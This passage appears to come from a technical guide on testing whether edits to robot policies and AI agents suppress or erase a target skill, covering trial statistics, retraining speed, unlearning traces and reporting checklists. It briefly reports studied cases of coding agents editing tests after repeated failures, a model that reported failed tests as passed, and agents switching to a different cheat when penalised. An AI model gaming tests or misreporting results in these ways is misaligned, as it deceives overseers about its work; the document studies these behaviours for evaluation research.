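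Percentages alone can make a difference look more certain than it is. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies, one that succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). There is still an 11% probability that the second policy is actually better.

Running both policies from the same starting states removes only some of the noise. Wang and colleagues tested one edited policy twice from the same 20 states and counted 4 successes on the target the first time and 1 the second, because neither the simulator nor the network's low-precision arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Engineers can run fewer trials by using a sequential test, which lets them stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other tests of the same quality.

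### Random edits, other strengths and temptation

An edit also has to be compared with random changes of the same size, to show how much of its effect comes from its direction. Wang and colleagues report results for only one random change. Compared with that change, the choice of direction accounts for about 75 percentage points of the middle-drawer vector's effect on its own task, but only 40 points of the top-drawer vector's. Testing several random changes would show how much the baseline varies.

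Testing a range of strengths shows whether a good result depends on an exact setting. When the team subtracted the vector for turning on the stove from π0.5, the robot still turned on the stove in every rollout at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, but never at 0.75, 1 or 1.25. It put the bowl on the plate in at least 90% of rollouts at all five strengths. The method therefore worked across a comfortable range, although the team ran only ten rollouts per setting and tested a single retained task. Testing several strengths can also expose side effects. In one language model, the strength that ended cheating also led the model to report failed tests as passed.

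The agent must also have a real opportunity to pursue the target goal. The mouse needs a fork where it would normally turn towards the cheese, and a coding agent needs tests that no honest solution can pass. A robot should sometimes start with the forbidden task half done, because Liu and colleagues found relapses from that state that did not occur from the usual starting position.

Rewording the instruction might also bring back a suppressed skill. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the request for the middle-drawer skill, and none restored it. But they did not search for a wording that would, and someone determined to make the robot open the drawer would probably try more than three.

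### Distinguishing suppression from erasure

None of these tests shows whether the ability is still stored in the network. One way to find out is to retrain the edited agent on the target and see how quickly the ability returns. If the edit erased the ability, retraining should take about as long as training an agent that never had it.

For the middle drawer, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the edited policy, the unedited policy and the base model they had trained their experts from, and tested each at intervals with 20 rollouts.

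| Fine-tuning steps | Base model, never had the skill | Edited policy | Unedited policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 95% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the edited policy had recovered most of the skill, while the base model still could not open the drawer. The subtraction had therefore suppressed the skill without erasing it. The timing of the measurements mattered because if the team had first looked after 500 steps, they would have seen no difference between the two and might have concluded that the skill had been erased.

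The comparison covers one skill and one training run, and it probably exaggerates the gap. The base model had apparently not learned the other nine tasks either, so it also had to learn how to act in this kitchen. A policy trained on the other nine tasks but not this one would be a fairer reference. Wang and colleagues had one from their comparison of removal methods but did not use it here.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, looked for traces of the training data instead. Thirty of their 130 demonstrations taught a robot arm to release a cup in the wrong place, so that the cup toppled. They edited the trained policy by further training and compared it with policies retrained without those 30 demonstrations. They used each policy's errors to guess which demonstrations it had been trained on. A score of 1 means the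 guesses are always right, and 0.5 means they are no better than chance.

One edit, which redirected the arm towards correct movements, restored success to 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 after retraining. But the score on the test for traces of the data stayed at 1.000, while retrained policies averaged 0.639. Training the policy to do worse on the 30 demonstrations lowered the score to 0.650 at one setting, about the level of a retrained policy, but moved the robot's actions further from those of the retrained policies. A robot can therefore behave well while traces of the data remain, or lose the traces that this test detects without behaving like one never trained on the data.

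Retrained policies also differ from one another, so Li and colleagues trained 19 to see how much variation to expect. Every edited policy they tested this way was more unusual than all 19. A policy drawn from the same population as the retrained ones would have only a $1/20=0.05$ probability of standing out that much. The test can show that an edited policy differs from a retrained one, but passing it would not prove that the data no longer influenced the policy. It also requires retraining 19 times, which is practical only for small policies.

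### When a reversible edit is enough

An edit that leaves the ability in the network is enough when the operator controls how the agent runs, nobody else has the weights, and the agent has stopped learning. For example, an operator might want a robot to leave one drawer shut for a month and then restore the skill. The operator should ideally restore it from a saved copy of the original weights, because subtracting the task vector and adding it back left about 8.5% of the weights slightly different in the 16-bit format Wang and colleagues used to run the policy.

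Suppression is not enough for a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone with a few demonstrations could retrain the skill. It is also risky if the agent will be trained further. The edited policy recovered the skill after only 250 training steps, so an operator might restore it by accident by fine-tuning on new data that contains some examples of it. At the least, the operator should repeat the whole test after every update. If the person who supplied a demonstration withdraws consent for its use, changing only the robot's behavior does not meet the request.

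### What the agent does instead

An agent that has stopped pursuing one goal may take up another that is no better. Ward and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot intends to obtain beans and operate the espresso machine only as steps towards the coffee, and it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. If an edit stopped this robot from using the machine, it would still have the goal of fetching coffee and might take a cup from somebody's desk instead.

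To detect substitutes, an engineer can score every rollout against all the agent's known goals, not only the one it was told to pursue. The pairwise choices that Brown and Young gave their maze agents would also work. The engineer can then use Ward and colleagues' test again to check a suspected substitute. If the robot leaves the cup on the desk once it is certain to get coffee anyway, coffee was its reason for taking the cup.

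Few studies of edits include such tests. Mini and colleagues showed that the mouse turned towards the corner when they subtracted the cheese vector. Meek and colleagues counted honest submissions as well as hacks, so a reader can see what replaced the cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues recorded three kinds of cheating separately, and found that an agent penalised for one kind learned another. In the subtraction experiments, a rollout counts as a success only if the robot completes the task it was given, so opening the top drawer when told to open the middle one would be scored the same as doing nothing.

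### Long runs

A deployed agent may meet the goal object many times. If it relapses in 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance of at least one relapse in 100 runs. Relapses may also become more likely as a run goes on. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' coding agent first edited a test after repeated failures, so a trial of two or three turns could easily have missed this.

Published tests include fairly long tasks, such as Meek and colleagues' coding problems and LIBERO's long suite, but each run started afresh. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates industrial robots that do one job after another without a reset. This is closer to real use, but nobody has yet compared policies on its seven tasks.

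Jobs within such a run depend on one another, because a part dropped in the first job may still be in the way in the tenth. The paper therefore recommends treating the run as the unit of evidence, or allowing for the dependence. If there are $r$ runs of $m$ jobs each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between jobs in the same run, a standard approximation for the number of independent jobs they are worth is

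$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{rm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.1$, 1,000 jobs split into 20 runs of 50 give only as much information as about 170 independent jobs. If the agent never pursued the target, the Wilson upper limit would be about 2.2% instead of 0.4%. An engineer who sees no relapses can't estimate $\rho$ from the runs, so the cautious choice is to use a sample size of 20, the number of runs.

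### What a study should report

Wang and colleagues propose a minimum set of figures for every edit. Adding the other tests gives this list:

- successes and rollouts for the target and for each retained task, before and after the edit, with intervals
- mean retention and the worst retained task, leaving out edits that did not suppress their target
- how often the agent failed to start, dropped something or moved erratically
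- every strength tried, and which starting states served for choosing it and which for testing
- results for random edits of the same size, and for situations where the unedited agent nearly always pursues the goal
- what the agent did instead of pursuing the target
- how fast the target returns with training, compared with an agent that never had it
- the length of the runs, and whether the agent's surroundings were reset between jobs
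- the data and training that the removal required, including any training done in advance
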